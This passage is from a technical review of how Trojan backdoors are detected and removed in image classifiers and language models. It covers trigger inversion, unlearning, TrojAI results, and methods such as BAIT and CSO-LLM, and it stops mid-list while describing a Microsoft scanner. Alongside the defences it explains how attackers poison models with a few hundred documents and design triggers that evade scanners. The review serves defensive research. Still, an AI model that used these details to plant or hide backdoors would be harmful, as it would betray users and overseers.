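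The theory only partly supports this correction. Zeng and colleagues estimate dδ/dθ with an equation that strictly holds only where ∂H/∂δ is 0, which is where the correction is not needed. They argue that a rough estimate is good enough, because related optimisation methods tolerate rough estimates of curvature. Their convergence proof also assumes a form of convexity that neural networks lack. The evidence for I-BAU is therefore mainly experimental. In tests, the attack success rate fell quickly, and much more smoothly than with plain alternation.

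On CIFAR-10, I-BAU and Neural Cleanse performed about equally well against five of the seven triggers that had a single target label. Neural Cleanse did much worse on the other two, leaving attack success at 34% for a Hello Kitty picture blended into the image and 47% for a smooth, nearly invisible pattern, compared with 13% and 18% for I-BAU. The gap was largest for an attack that shifts every class to the next one. Every label is then a target, so none stands out, and Neural Cleanse left attack success at 83%. I-BAU reduced it to 10%, but clean accuracy fell from 86% to 80%.

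I-BAU also worked with only 100 clean images in one test where Neural Cleanse failed, although accuracy fell by 8 points. For the main CIFAR-10 results, however, Zeng and colleagues reported I-BAU at the point where its accuracy had dropped to about that of the most effective rival method. A defender with one suspect model has no such reference point and would need another rule for deciding when to stop.

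*BEEAR* (2024) applies the same idea to language models. Embeddings are the vectors that represent text inside the model. The method searches for changes to them that cause unwanted responses, then fine-tunes the model to respond safely despite those changes.

### How many examples a language model needs

A defender who already knows the trigger only has to fine-tune the model. For a language model, the equivalent of stamping the trigger on an image is inserting the trigger phrase into ordinary text and keeping the ordinary response. *Simulate and Eliminate* (2024) calls training on these examples overwrite supervised fine-tuning, and reports that it eliminates a Trojan when the defender knows the exact trigger.

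*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) mainly examines how many poisoned documents it takes to plant a Trojan. The researchers trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (adjustable weights), and 250 poisoned documents were enough to make any of them produce gibberish after a trigger. The number did not grow with model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest.

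They tested removal on other models, which they had trained to switch from English to German after a trigger of three Latin words. In OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, 100 corrective examples reduced attack success to below 30%, but more examples did not reduce it to 0. In Pythia-6.9B, an open research model, 2,000 examples reduced it to almost 0.

These examples were German questions answered in English, without the trigger. Souly and colleagues trained against the behaviour itself because they were imitating safety training, with German answers standing in for harmful ones. Their result suggests that a defender who knows what a Trojan does may be able to suppress it with little fine-tuning, even without knowing the trigger. It doesn't measure how much fine-tuning is needed to unlearn a known trigger. The approach also suits only behaviour that the model should never show, since a model repaired this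 way has learned to answer German speakers in English. Souly and colleagues add that GPT-3.5-turbo may have been an easy case, because OpenAI's fine-tuning service probably stored the Trojan in relatively few weights.

In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) tested fine-tuning with known triggers on six language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, which carried up to eight Trojans each. Every trigger was a sequence of three uncommon words, and the effects included switching to French, writing in capitals and producing the sentence "MY NAME IS BOB". To remove a Trojan, they inserted its trigger into 1% of a set of ordinary texts, left the rest of each text unchanged, and trained for 20 steps of 1,024 texts, so about 205 of some 20,000 texts contained the trigger. This suppressed the Trojan, while the same training without any triggers had no effect on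 it.

Bouger and colleagues found that removing one Trojan sometimes disabled others too. In Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, unlearning the trigger for German also disabled the one for French, although the training texts never contained the French trigger. The fixed-sentence Trojans usually survived the removal of others. A repair also disabled another Trojan when it changed the model's internal activity in much the same way as repairing that Trojan directly would have. Bouger and colleagues acknowledge that the models may partly have learned to ignore any odd group of three rare words, so the effect may be weaker for triggers that look different.

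A few hundred examples are not always enough to remove a Trojan, even with the exact trigger. In *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026) applied overwrite fine-tuning to two models with 4 billion parameters, Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen3, each in six versions with different Trojans. Attack success fell to 1% or less for the four Trojans that produced an insult or a refusal. Fine-tuning on the same prompts without the trigger left attack success at 65% to 69% on average across all six Trojans.

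After the repair, the share of harmful requests that models with refusal Trojans complied with rose by 12 to 19 percentage points. Training the models not to refuse when the trigger is present apparently also made them less likely to refuse when they should.

The other two Trojans inserted a secret key into computer code, and they still succeeded 84% to 91.5% of the time after overwrite fine-tuning. Kim and colleagues had put the trigger into general prompts, but these Trojans act only on requests for code. The models therefore probably responded normally to most of the training examples already, which left almost no error to correct. Kim and colleagues' own method, which edits the weights directly, reduced both success rates to 0%, but they had calibrated it on coding prompts. Overwrite fine-tuning might have done much better with the same prompts, so a defender needs to know both the trigger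 and the kinds of request that activate the Trojan.

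## What must be true of the Trojan for this to work?

Trigger inversion followed by unlearning works best on a small, fixed patch that sends every image to one label. As first published, Neural Cleanse assumes that the trigger is small, that few labels are infected and that each infected label has one trigger. It also assumes that the trigger works on inputs of every class, that it is the same pattern on every image, and that clean labels have no triggers of similar size. Wang and colleagues planted Trojans that broke several of these assumptions. In some tests the search still found the trigger, and only the statistical test for infected labels failed. This is less serious than missing the trigger, because a defender can repair every label without knowing which ones are infected.

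### How large the trigger can be

Wang and colleagues planted white-square triggers of increasing size in the traffic-sign network, from 4 × 4 pixels (1.6% of the image) to 16 × 16 (25%). The recovered triggers grew with the planted ones. Beyond 14 × 14 pixels, or about 19% of the image, the trigger recovered for the target label was about as large as those recovered for clean labels, and its anomaly index fell below the threshold of 2.

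This limit depends on how large a patch it takes to move the images of all the other classes to one clean label. The method detected triggers covering up to 18% of the image in the digit network, which has 10 labels, and up to 39% in the YouTube network, which has 1,283. Wang and colleagues' explanation is that the patch has to be larger when there are more labels. That can't be the whole explanation, though, since the traffic-sign network has four times as many labels as the digit network and almost the same limit.

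They also point out that people notice large triggers more easily. This is true of a white square covering a fifth of a road sign, but not of a colour filter, which can change every pixel and still leave the photograph looking ordinary.

The complexity of the pattern seems to matter less than its size. When Wang and colleagues gave every pixel of the square a random colour, they detected the Trojan in all four BadNets models. Unlearning then reduced the attack success rate to below 4.2% and lowered clean accuracy by at most 3.1 points. The method also handled triangle and checkerboard triggers in the traffic-sign network.

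### How many labels can be infected

The anomaly index compares each label's mask with the median, so it works only when most labels are clean. Suppose five of a classifier's ten labels are infected, with mask sizes of 14, 15, 16, 17 and 18, and the clean labels have masks of 88, 95, 97, 102 and 110. The median is 53, far from both groups, so the scaled deviation is large, at about 57. The smallest mask therefore has an index of only 39 ÷ 57, or about 0.7. When a mask of 16 was the only small one among ten, its index was about 8.5.

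In real networks, detection failed before half the labels were infected. Wang and colleagues gave each infected label its own trigger and increased the number of infected labels. In the traffic-sign network, the infected labels became very hard to identify once more than 8 of the 43 labels were infected. Detection worked with up to 3 of 10 labels infected in the digit network, 24 of 65 in the PubFig network and 375 of 1,283 in the YouTube network.

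The search still recovered the correct trigger for every infected label in the traffic-sign network, and these triggers were all smaller than those of the clean labels. A person looking at the recovered patches could have seen that something was wrong. Wang and colleagues also infected all 43 labels and then unlearned all 43 recovered triggers, which reduced the average attack success rate to 2.83%. A cautious defender can therefore skip the outlier test and repair every label.

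An attacker loses little by infecting many labels. The digit, traffic-sign and PubFig networks could all learn a separate trigger for every label without losing accuracy on clean inputs. The triggers became noticeably less reliable only in the YouTube network, once they covered more than about 200 labels.

### Several triggers for one label

The search returns one trigger for each label, so a second trigger for the same label can survive the repair. In the traffic-sign network, three rounds of repair removed nine triggers, all identical white squares placed at the corners, the edges and the centre of the image. Repeated repair also worked in the other three BadNets models, where it brought the success rate of every trigger below 5%.

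The first round removed only one trigger, so the next two must have disabled the other eight. This probably happened because the squares looked alike, so learning to ignore some helped the network ignore the rest. Nine unrelated patterns might take more rounds. A defender who doesn't know how many triggers there are would have to continue until the search no longer finds an unusually small trigger.

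An attacker can also split a trigger into two parts. In a model that answers written questions about pictures, a Trojan can require one pattern in the picture and another in the question. A search that changes only the picture or only the text misses it. TIJO, developed by the SRI team in TrojAI, searches for both parts together. It looks for the visual part in the features the model extracts from objects in the picture, because the step from pixels to features is separate from the rest of the model. According to Reese and colleagues, TIJO raised the area under the ROC curve on these Trojans from 0.6 to 0.92.

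### Triggers that work on only some classes

Neural Cleanse looks for one patch that moves images of every other class to the target label. If the attacker's patch only makes the network misclassify stop signs as speed limits, it doesn't meet this condition, and the search may not find an unusually small patch. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) says that trigger reconstruction in general assumes the trigger works on images of every other class.

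The remedy is to search each pair of classes separately, using only images of the first class and looking for a patch that makes the network classify them as the second. Wang and colleagues did this for a Trojan that affected a single pair of digits, and both detection and repair succeeded. That was one easy case, however, and searching every pair in the traffic-sign network would take 1,806 searches instead of 43.

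Searching by pairs also makes false alarms more likely. A patch that moves every class to a label also moves any one of them, so the smallest patch for a pair is never larger than the smallest patch for all classes. It can be much smaller if the network represents the two classes similarly. The defender then has to distinguish the Trojan's trigger from the small patches that many pairs have even without a Trojan.

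Pairs are also the natural way to handle the attack that shifts every class to the next one, which Neural Cleanse largely failed to remove. The same trigger sends stop signs to one label and warning signs to another, so it has no single target label. In the test with 43 infected labels, by contrast, each trigger had a single target, so the ordinary search could find it.

### Triggers that are not patches

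Neural Cleanse models a trigger as a fixed pattern that replaces some of an image's pixels, but many newer triggers do not fit this formula. *DISTIL* (Mirzaei, 2025) describes a shift from visible, static triggers to subtle changes such as warping and to triggers that differ between images. A photo filter, for example, changes each pixel according to its original colour, so no single pattern describes what it adds. The most general of the newer triggers are semantic triggers, which vary with the image and blend into its meaningful features.

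In *UNICORN*, Wang, Mei and colleagues (2023), a different group from the one that developed Neural Cleanse, measured how much this matters. They trained 20 clean and 20 Trojaned classifiers on CIFAR-10 for each of three triggers. Neural Cleanse identified 19 of the 20 Trojaned models when the trigger was a patch, but only 2 when it was an Instagram filter and 8 when it was a warp.

A patch can sometimes imitate part of such a trigger, which is how the improved search by Tao and colleagues detected four models with warping triggers. But a defender can't rely on this, and a rough imitation may work poorly for unlearning. Other researchers have therefore changed what they search for.

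### FeatureRE: a search inside the network

FeatureRE looks for the trigger's effect on the network's internal features as well as for a change to the image. Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022) observed in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* that a successful trigger works whatever else is in the image. Some neurons must therefore take roughly the same values whenever the trigger is present, and those values must determine the label regardless of the other neurons.

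Let A be the part of the network up to the last convolutional layer, B the rest, and a = A(x) the features of an image x. The Trojan then corresponds to the set

H = {a : m · a = m · t}

Here m is a mask that selects some of the features, and t holds the values the trigger gives them. Suppose a network has three features and the trigger always sets the third to 8. A stop sign with the trigger might have the features (2, 5, 8) and a warning sign (6, 1, 8). Both points lie on the plane where the third feature is 8. Wang, Mei and colleagues call such a set a hyperplane, although if the mask selects several features, it is strictly the intersection of several hyperplanes.

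In tests on networks with six kinds of Trojan, including patches, filters and warps, most images with the trigger produced similar values in the neurons most relevant to the Trojan, while clean images did not.

The search minimises

ℓ(y, B((1 − m) · a + m · t))

over the mask m and a function F that changes the image. F is itself a small neural network that takes in an image and produces an altered one, so it can represent a filter or a warp as well as a patch. The values t are the average features of the altered images. The search has three constraints:

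- ‖F(x) − x‖ ≤ τ₁, which keeps the altered image close to the original.
- std(m · A(F(x))) ≤ τ₂, which keeps the selected features nearly the same across altered images. This is the hyperplane constraint.
- ‖m‖ ≤ τ₃, which limits the mask to 5% of the features by default.

Searching for m and t alone could return feature values that no real image could produce, because many combinations of values lead to the target label. Including F ties the features to an actual change in the image.

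In the detection tests, the defender had ten clean images per class. The table shows how many of 20 Trojaned CIFAR-10 models FeatureRE and K-Arm each detected for each kind of trigger. K-Arm searches for patches.

| Trigger | Found by K-Arm | Found by FeatureRE |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | 20 | 20 |
| Instagram filter | 0 | 18 |
| Warping | 9 | 18 |
| Different pattern for each image | 2 | 19 |

FeatureRE also flagged one of the 20 clean models in each test, while K-Arm flagged none. FeatureRE's accuracy averaged 93% across the main tests, but was 85% when the attacker had poisoned the training data without changing any labels. Wang, Mei and colleagues suspect that this kind of attack mixes the Trojan's features with ordinary ones, which would weaken the separation between them that the method depends on.

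FeatureRE repairs a model by reversing the sign of the selected neurons' activations, without fine-tuning. In five tests with filters, warps and image-specific patterns, this reduced the average attack success rate from 96.76% to 0.26%, and clean accuracy fell by about 0.2 points. Given the same clean images, I-BAU, which combines searching and training in one optimisation, left attack success at 7.29% and lost about 5 points of accuracy. But FeatureRE's result depends on selecting enough neurons. When the mask was limited to 1% of the features, a warping trigger still worked 58% of the time after the repair.

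### UNICORN: a learned change of representation

A trigger that covers the whole image can be small when the image is represented differently. One known trigger is a faint wave pattern, which alters nearly every pixel. If a computer describes the image as a sum of waves of different frequencies, the same trigger changes only a few numbers. UNICORN builds on this by defining a trigger as

x′ = φ⁻¹((1 − m) · φ(x) + m · t)

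The function φ converts the image to another representation, where the mask and pattern are applied, and φ⁻¹ converts the result back to pixels. If φ leaves the image unchanged, this is the Neural Cleanse formula.

The defender does not know which representation the attacker used, so the program has to learn φ along with the mask and the pattern. It uses one neural network for φ and another for φ⁻¹, and requires that applying one after the other nearly reproduces the original image. It also limits the mask to 10% of the new representation and keeps the altered image visually similar to the original.

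These constraints are too weak on their own, because two flexible networks can learn many transformations that have nothing to do with the Trojan. UNICORN therefore adds a constraint on the features. It combines the features that seem to carry the trigger in one image with the remaining features of other clean images, and requires the network to still output the target label. In one set of tests, the recovered triggers worked on 94% of unseen images with this constraint and on 65% without it.

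Across eight attacks and nine network designs, UNICORN's recovered triggers had an average success rate of 95.6%. In the detection test on which Neural Cleanse did badly, UNICORN found all 20 models with filter triggers and 18 of the 20 with warp triggers, and wrongly flagged one clean model in 20. It took 2.7 times as long as Neural Cleanse.

A recovered trigger's high success rate does not show that it works in the same way as the planted one. Wang, Mei and colleagues also compared the internal activity that the two produced, using a similarity score with a maximum of 1. The score was 0.88 for a patch, 0.80 for a warp, 0.72 for a filter and 0.69 for a trigger that reduces the number of colour levels in the image. They tested inversion and detection but not repair, so their experiments do not show whether unlearning these triggers would remove the Trojans.

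### MARTINI: fine-tuning on reconstructed images

MARTINI applies unlearning to semantic triggers. It produces images that have the same effect on the suspect model as the attacker's, then fine-tunes the model on the images it produced, with their correct labels.

To make the images, MARTINI uses an encoder, which turns a picture into features, and a decoder, which turns features back into a picture. An adjustable layer between them replaces each feature value with a weighted sum of that value and its neighbours. MARTINI adjusts the weights until the suspect model misclassifies the resulting pictures, with penalties that keep each picture close to the original.

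The weighted sum lets the trigger vary with the image. If the layer multiplies a value by 1.2 and ignores its neighbours, a value of 50 rises by 10 and a value of 100 rises by 20. A single weight is enough to describe this change, which is impossible with a fixed pattern. With many weights acting on many features, the layer can approximate filters and other style changes.

*Mitigating Backdoor Attacks via Trigger Reconstruction and Model Hardening* (2026) introduced a removal method called MARTINI and tested it against 14 attacks on image classifiers. MARTINI cut the average attack success rate from 96.56% to 5.17%, while the best of 12 other methods reduced it only to 26.56%. MARTINI also weakened Trojans in object detectors and in models that classify the sentiment of text.

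The most useful test may be the one on models from TrojAI, because they were trained by NIST rather than by MARTINI's developers. It covered 34 sign classifiers with filter triggers. Fine-tuning on clean images alone repaired 17 of them, and MARTINI repaired all 34. Removing half of these Trojans therefore did not require reconstructing the trigger, but removing the rest took more than clean data.

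FeatureRE's lower average (0.26%, against 5.17% for MARTINI) doesn't show that it works better, because the two methods were tested on different attacks and models. MARTINI's tests were broader, and an average over 14 attacks can include some that the method handles much less well than others. Both methods assume that the altered image resembles the original. Attackers can design Trojans specifically to defeat trigger inversion, and some of these have evaded gradient-based searches.

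### When a clean model has small triggers too

Detection also assumes that no clean label has a trigger as small as the attacker's. Natural Trojans violate this assumption. If most photographs of planes in the training data show blue sky, a classifier may learn to treat a patch of blue as strong evidence of a plane. Adding a small blue patch to many other pictures could then make the classifier label them as planes, even though no attacker has tampered with the model.

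In *Model Orthogonalization*, Tao, Liu and colleagues define the distance between two classes as how hard it is to change all or most images of one so that the model assigns them to the other. They found that these distances were very small in many publicly available models and often contradicted human judgement, with turtles closer to birds than cats were to dogs, so a defender can't predict by eye which classes will produce natural Trojans.

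Natural Trojans cause false alarms because the search measures only how easily a change produces a label, and a natural weakness can make that as easy as a planted one can. Reese and colleagues report that natural Trojans were common in the second TrojAI round, whose models had not been adversarially trained.

The problem is worse in object detectors, which locate and label several objects in one picture. Patches found by optimisation can fool untampered detectors more than 50% of the time. Searches for planted triggers often return imperfect versions that work only 50% to 70% of the time, so the success rate alone cannot show whether a detector has a Trojan. ODSCAN, the Purdue team's scanner for object detectors, also uses the model's confidence in each mislabelled object. On 594 models, it was right 94% of the time, compared with 61% for scanners adapted from image classification.

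### How Ex-Ray tells them apart

Ex-Ray compares the neurons that distinguish two classes in clean images with the neurons a recovered trigger works through. It finds the trigger's neurons by swapping neuron values between images of one class with and without the trigger. Suppose neurons 4, 9 and 15 distinguish stop signs from speed-limit signs. If the trigger works through neurons 4, 9 and 21, it mostly imitates a real difference between the signs, and Ex-Ray treats it as natural. If it works through neurons 30 and 31, which play no part in telling the signs apart, that suggests someone planted it.

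The check also improved scanners other than Neural Cleanse, raising overall accuracy by 17% to 41% for ABS and by 2% to 15% for SRI's scanner. FeatureRE uses the same comparison to separate planted triggers from universal perturbations.

An attacker could evade Ex-Ray by choosing a trigger that looks like a normal feature of the target class. The Trojan could then work through the usual neurons, and Ex-Ray's rule would classify it as natural. A defender who intends to repair the model may be safer unlearning such a trigger whatever its origin, since anyone who discovers a natural weakness can exploit it too.

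### Whether patching a false alarm does harm

Wang and colleagues lost less than 1% of clean accuracy when they also repaired the falsely flagged labels. This rules out widespread damage, but accuracy on those labels could still have fallen sharply. In the YouTube model, the 23 falsely flagged labels are only 1.8% of the total. If all labels were equally common and the repair had made the model misclassify half the images of those 23 people, overall accuracy would have fallen by just 0.9 points.

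Unlearning a trigger recovered for a clean label may do some damage, because the trigger often contains real features of that class, such as part of a digit's shape. Unlearning it trains the network on images that contain these features but belong to other classes, so the network may rely on the features less when classifying genuine examples. The clean images in the training mix limit this effect if they include enough examples of the affected class. A defender should therefore check accuracy on each patched class separately.

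### Inversion's record in TrojAI

The TrojAI programme provides the broadest evidence on how often these assumptions hold. Reese and colleagues report that inversion methods performed acceptably in more than half of its rounds, and they list results for 17 rounds from teams at Purdue, SRI and Indiana University. The table groups these results by task and gives areas under the ROC curve.

| Task | Rounds | Best score in each round | Lowest score by any team |
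|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification | 5 | 0.86 to 0.93 | 0.61 |
| Text (sentiment, names, question answering) | 5 | 0.92 to 0.95 | 0.75 |
| Object detection | 2 | 0.93 and 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Agents trained by reinforcement learning | 2 | 1.00 and 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Cybersecurity | 2 | 0.71 and 0.99 | 0.71 |
| Large language models | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The perfect scores are weak evidence about trigger inversion. For reinforcement learning, SRI's method examined how small changes in an agent's observations affected its decisions, and Reese and colleagues acknowledge that it did not explicitly invert triggers. For language models, Purdue's method searched for the text that the Trojan makes a model produce, and SRI's looked for unusually well-memorised sequences. The results for images, text and object detection, where the best methods scored between 0.86 and 0.96, are better evidence.

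In the image round of February 2021, SRI scored 0.93, Purdue 0.90 and Indiana 0.61 on the same task. Success therefore depends heavily on how a team designs and tunes its search, as well as on whether the Trojan fits the assumptions.

Some methods also relied on resources that an ordinary defender lacks. SRI's TopoTrigger passes its recovered triggers to a separate classifier trained on models already known to be clean or Trojaned. The classifier's accuracy rose by about 10% for each tenfold increase in the number of these models. A defender who has only the suspect model should expect worse results.

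A good area under the curve also doesn't guarantee a usable verdict, because it measures only whether Trojaned models tend to receive higher scores than clean ones. TrojAI also recorded cross-entropy, which heavily penalises confident mistakes. Lower is better, and answering "50%" for every model gives about 0.69. Purdue's entries on image classifiers scored between 0.30 and 0.34, but one Indiana entry scored 6.19, even though its area under the curve was 0.71.

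Reese and colleagues' list of limitations largely matches these tests. They write that inversion assumes a consistent trigger that is small in feature space, can struggle when several triggers share a target label, and often needs a lot of computation and careful tuning. Being small in feature space is a looser requirement than being small on the image, which is why FeatureRE can find a filter that changes every pixel. They also list triggers designed to be indistinguishable from ordinary data. This limitation is harder to overcome, because even with a better search, the defender couldn't tell the attacker's trigger from a natural one. They recommend combining inversion with other detection methods.

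## How does the method change for language models?

To find a trigger, Neural Cleanse changes pixels gradually and tries each label in turn as the target. Text can't be changed gradually because it is made of discrete tokens, and a model that generates free text has no fixed list of labels to try.

### The size of the search

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^25 five-token phrases. A computer that tested a billion phrases per second would need more than 300 million years to try them all.

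Gradients are less useful for recovering triggers in text than in images. A language model converts each token into an embedding, and the gradient gives the direction to shift that embedding to make a given output more likely. But the shifted embedding almost never matches a real token, so it doesn't correspond to any text a user could type.

If the model writes text, the defender also has to guess what the Trojan makes it write. *BAIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a seven-token sentence praising a political candidate. Meta's Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, which allows about 3 × 10^31 sequences of that length. Neural Cleanse would have to repeat its trigger search for each one.

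Searching for the trigger and the output together did not work either. Shen, Cheng and colleagues planted a Trojan in a Llama 2 model, with "Thunder rolls across the sky" as the trigger and a fixed sentence defending animal cruelty as the output. They ran four existing text-search methods, which adjusted a candidate trigger to make different prompts all produce the same answer, working through the output one token at a time. After 1,000 steps, all four had a loss of around 4.5, compared with 0.1 for the true trigger and output.

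### Mixtures of tokens

Models that only classify text still have a short list of labels, so a defender has to deal only with the gaps between tokens. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Constrained Optimization with Dynamic Bound-scaling for Effective NLP Backdoor Defense*, do this with a search called DBS. Each position in the trigger starts as a weighted mixture of every token in the vocabulary:

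e = Σ αⱼ · e(cⱼ), with αⱼ = exp(wⱼ ÷ T) ÷ Σ exp(wₖ ÷ T)

Here e(cⱼ) is the embedding of token j, and αⱼ is that token's share of the mixture. The shares are positive and add up to 1. The program adjusts the scores wⱼ by gradient descent, much as Neural Cleanse adjusts its mask.

A mixture of thousands of tokens can produce the target label even if no real phrase does, because the model never saw such mixtures in training. Lowering the temperature T brings the mixture closer to a single token. Suppose a vocabulary has three tokens with scores of 2, 1 and 0. Their shares are 0.37, 0.33 and 0.30 at a temperature of 10, and 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 at a temperature of 1. At 0.2, the top token has a share of 0.993.

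DBS starts at a high temperature, where the loss changes smoothly, and lowers it gradually. At a low temperature, the loss changes abruptly from one token to the next, so a search that starts there gets stuck on a token that hardly works. The planted trigger has a low loss at every temperature, so the region of good mixtures should shrink around it as the temperature falls.

Unusually for a search of this kind, DBS can detect when it has gone wrong. The attacker trained the model to respond to the trigger almost every time, so the real trigger must have a loss close to 0. If the search settles at a higher loss, DBS randomises its position, and if that fails, it raises the temperature again.

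Shen, Liu and colleagues used the recovered triggers to remove Trojans, which lowered the attack success rate from 0.987 to 0.058. Their fine-tuning trains the model away from the target label when the recovered trigger is present, whereas the unlearning used on images trains it towards the correct label. In a task with two labels, such as judging whether a review is positive or negative, the two methods have much the same effect on texts from the non-target class.

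The result is comparable to the original repairs of image classifiers. The evidence for detection is broader, coming from 1,584 TrojAI models and 120 others, but all of them had a limited set of possible outputs.

### Ordinary words that work like triggers

Natural Trojans are hard to avoid in text. Adding "magnificent" to a negative film review pushes a classifier towards "positive", even if nobody has tampered with the model. A search for words that change the label will therefore find many that are ordinary evidence for the target class.

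Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CSO-LLM*, measured the problem on a small Google model, Flan-T5-small, which they had trained to call film reviews positive after the phrase "Tell me seriously". They added each of about 30,000 tokens to negative reviews and ranked the tokens by how strongly they pushed the model towards "positive". Words such as "Effective" and "adept" came first. "Seriously" came 830th, so a program that builds phrases from the best single tokens would have discarded it.

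Their remedy is a penalty on candidates that resemble the target class. It compares the shift that a candidate causes in the model's internal activity with the shift from a negative review to a positive one. The search then minimises

J(z) = M(z) + λ · C(z)

where z is the candidate trigger. M(z) is the average probability of the correct label minus that of the target label, so it is low when the candidate works. C(z) is the average cosine similarity between the two shifts, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite.

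With λ set to 50, "Effective" scores 0.241 + 50 × 0.327, or about 16.6, while "seriously" scores 0.798 + 50 × 0.100, or about 5.8. The penalty moves "seriously" from 830th place to 2nd and "Effective" from 1st to 2,354th. Ex-Ray uses a similar distinction to judge triggers after an image search has finished, whereas here the distinction guides the search.

CSO-LLM keeps the 20 best candidates, tries adding another token to each, and stops when longer phrases no longer improve the score much. Li, Yang and colleagues tested it on Alibaba's Qwen3-4B, which they had trained to sort questions into seven topics. They made ten Trojaned models for each trigger and poisoning method.

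| Planted trigger | Poisoned examples | Tokens recovered by CSO-LLM | Tokens recovered by DBS |
|---|---|---|---|
| "mb" | False labels | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| "mb" | Correct labels | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| "Tell me seriously" | False labels | 30 of 30 | 1 of 30 |
| "Tell me seriously" | Correct labels | 25 of 30 | 0 of 30 |

DBS recovered triggers poorly here but succeeded in removing Trojans in the other test. These results are compatible because the two tests used different models, and a substitute phrase may be enough for unlearning. A successful repair therefore doesn't prove that the defender has found the attacker's words.

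CSO-LLM has so far recovered only short triggers, in models that answer with a single token from a known list. Li, Yang and colleagues also restricted the search to about 58,000 English tokens, reasonably assuming that foreign words would look suspicious in an English task. They did not test whether unlearning the recovered phrases removes the Trojan.

An attacker who knows about the penalty can choose a trigger that resembles the target class. CSO-LLM missed all ten models with the trigger "fabulous magnificent". But this trigger made the Trojan less secret, because other positive words also activated it, with a median success rate of 42%.

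### Triggers that are not phrases

Some text triggers contain no fixed words. A Trojan can respond to a biblical style or a particular sentence structure, which no mixture of tokens can represent. *BadLLM-TG* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a large language model to propose the trigger, since the model can describe a style in words and rewrite a text to match.

The proposing model, Llama 3.3 70B, reads examples that carry the suspected target label, looks for a pattern, and adds it to texts from other classes. It then revises its instructions using the Trojaned classifier's loss on these texts, which measures how close they come to the target label. In one run, it identified the abbreviation "cf" in the first round. By the third round, it was adding "cf" to reviews and changing the classifier's answer.

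Zhang and colleagues then fine-tuned the classifier on the altered texts with their original labels. Across three datasets and four kinds of trigger, the average attack success rate fell from 93.3% to 14.3%, and clean accuracy fell from 91.9% to 88.6%. The repair worked best on fixed-sentence triggers, which still succeeded about 5% of the time, compared with about 19% each for biblical style and sentence structure. In one film-review classifier, repairing a sentence-structure Trojan lowered clean accuracy from 90.6% to 70.3%.

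The main objection is that this defender has the poisoned training set. One in five examples contained the trigger, so the model proposing triggers had access to examples of the real one. Someone who downloads a finished model has no such examples. The experiment is evidence that fine-tuning can weaken a style trigger once the defender can imitate it, but it is weaker evidence that anyone can recover such a trigger from the weights.

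### Searching for the output

For models that write text, BAIT searches for the attacker's output instead of the trigger. This is easier because a language model learns to predict each token from the ones before it. When it learns to produce the attacker's sentence after the trigger, it also learns to continue that sentence from its earlier tokens.

Suppose an attacker poisons 1% of the training examples, and every poisoned answer starts with the same rare token. If one in 32,000 clean answers also starts with that token, the poisoned share of all answers starting with it is

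0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.99 ÷ 32,000) ≈ 99.7%

The model therefore learns that the rest of the attacker's sentence almost always follows this token. A defender who supplies the token can get the model to produce the rest without the trigger. Shen, Cheng and colleagues use this reasoning to prove a lower bound on the expected probability of each further token in the attacker's sentence. The bound is about 0.78 for a typical attack on Llama 3 8B with 1% of the data poisoned.

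BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as the start of an answer to 20 clean prompts. It averages the model's predictions over the prompts, adds the most likely next token, and continues for up to 20 tokens. It abandons a starting token if the predictions become too uncertain. With a vocabulary of 32,000, this takes at most 640,000 steps, apart from some extra checks. BAIT reports a Trojan if the tokens of any resulting sentence have an average probability above 0.9.

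The extra checks matter when the attacker's sentence starts with a common word. In one model, the sentence was "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive." After "We", the average probability over 20 prompts was 0.26 for "are" and 0.17 for "have". Always taking the most likely token led to a harmless sentence about looking for a web developer. When no token is clearly the most likely, BAIT also computes the probabilities of the token after each candidate. "Kidnapped" followed "We have" with a probability of 0.99, while the most likely word after "We are" had a probability of 0.17, so BAIT chose "have".

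On 122 open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, BAIT had an average area under the ROC curve of 0.98. Five existing search methods, including DBS, averaged 0.61 after Shen, Cheng and colleagues adapted them to look for a trigger and an output together. BAIT also separated all the Trojaned models from the clean ones in a set of 20 larger models. It needs only the probabilities of the output tokens, so it worked on three OpenAI models that the researchers poisoned through the company's fine-tuning service. In two of these, it recovered the output exactly.

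An attacker can weaken the links between the tokens of the target sentence by scattering pieces of it through clean answers. This brought BAIT's score just below its threshold when the attacker had altered 40% of the training data. But the model's answers also became much worse, and it produced the attacker's sentence on about 9% of prompts without the trigger.

### What the defender still lacks

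BAIT can detect a Trojan in a model and identify the output it produces, but unlearning the Trojan requires inputs that activate it. Fine-tuning on ordinary prompts with ordinary answers is of little use, just as fine-tuning on clean images alone hardly affected the BadNets models.

Knowing the output narrows the search for the trigger but doesn't make it easy. The defender still has to search the 10^25 or more possible phrases for one that works on many prompts. That phrase must also make the model produce every token of the output in order, and one wrong token early on can change everything after it.

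The defender could also train the model never to produce the recovered sentence, as Souly and colleagues trained a model to stop answering in German. That may be acceptable if the sentence is an instruction to delete a database. It is risky for another Trojan that Shen, Cheng and colleagues examined, which made the model refuse to translate. BAIT recovered "Sorry, I can't help you with that", which the model needs for refusing harmful requests.

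*From Poisoned to Aware*, a paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, proposes training the Trojaned model to examine its own behaviour and state its trigger. The training uses reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. If the stated trigger is right, the defender can insert it into prompts and proceed with unlearning as usual.

### Getting the model to leak its trigger

Language models memorise some of their training text, and the poisoned examples contain the trigger. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, built a scanner at Microsoft that exploits this. It works in four steps:

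1. It gives the model only the standard text that comes before a user's message, so the model continues by writing a message of its own. The scanner repeats this with 510 different settings for how the model picks its words.
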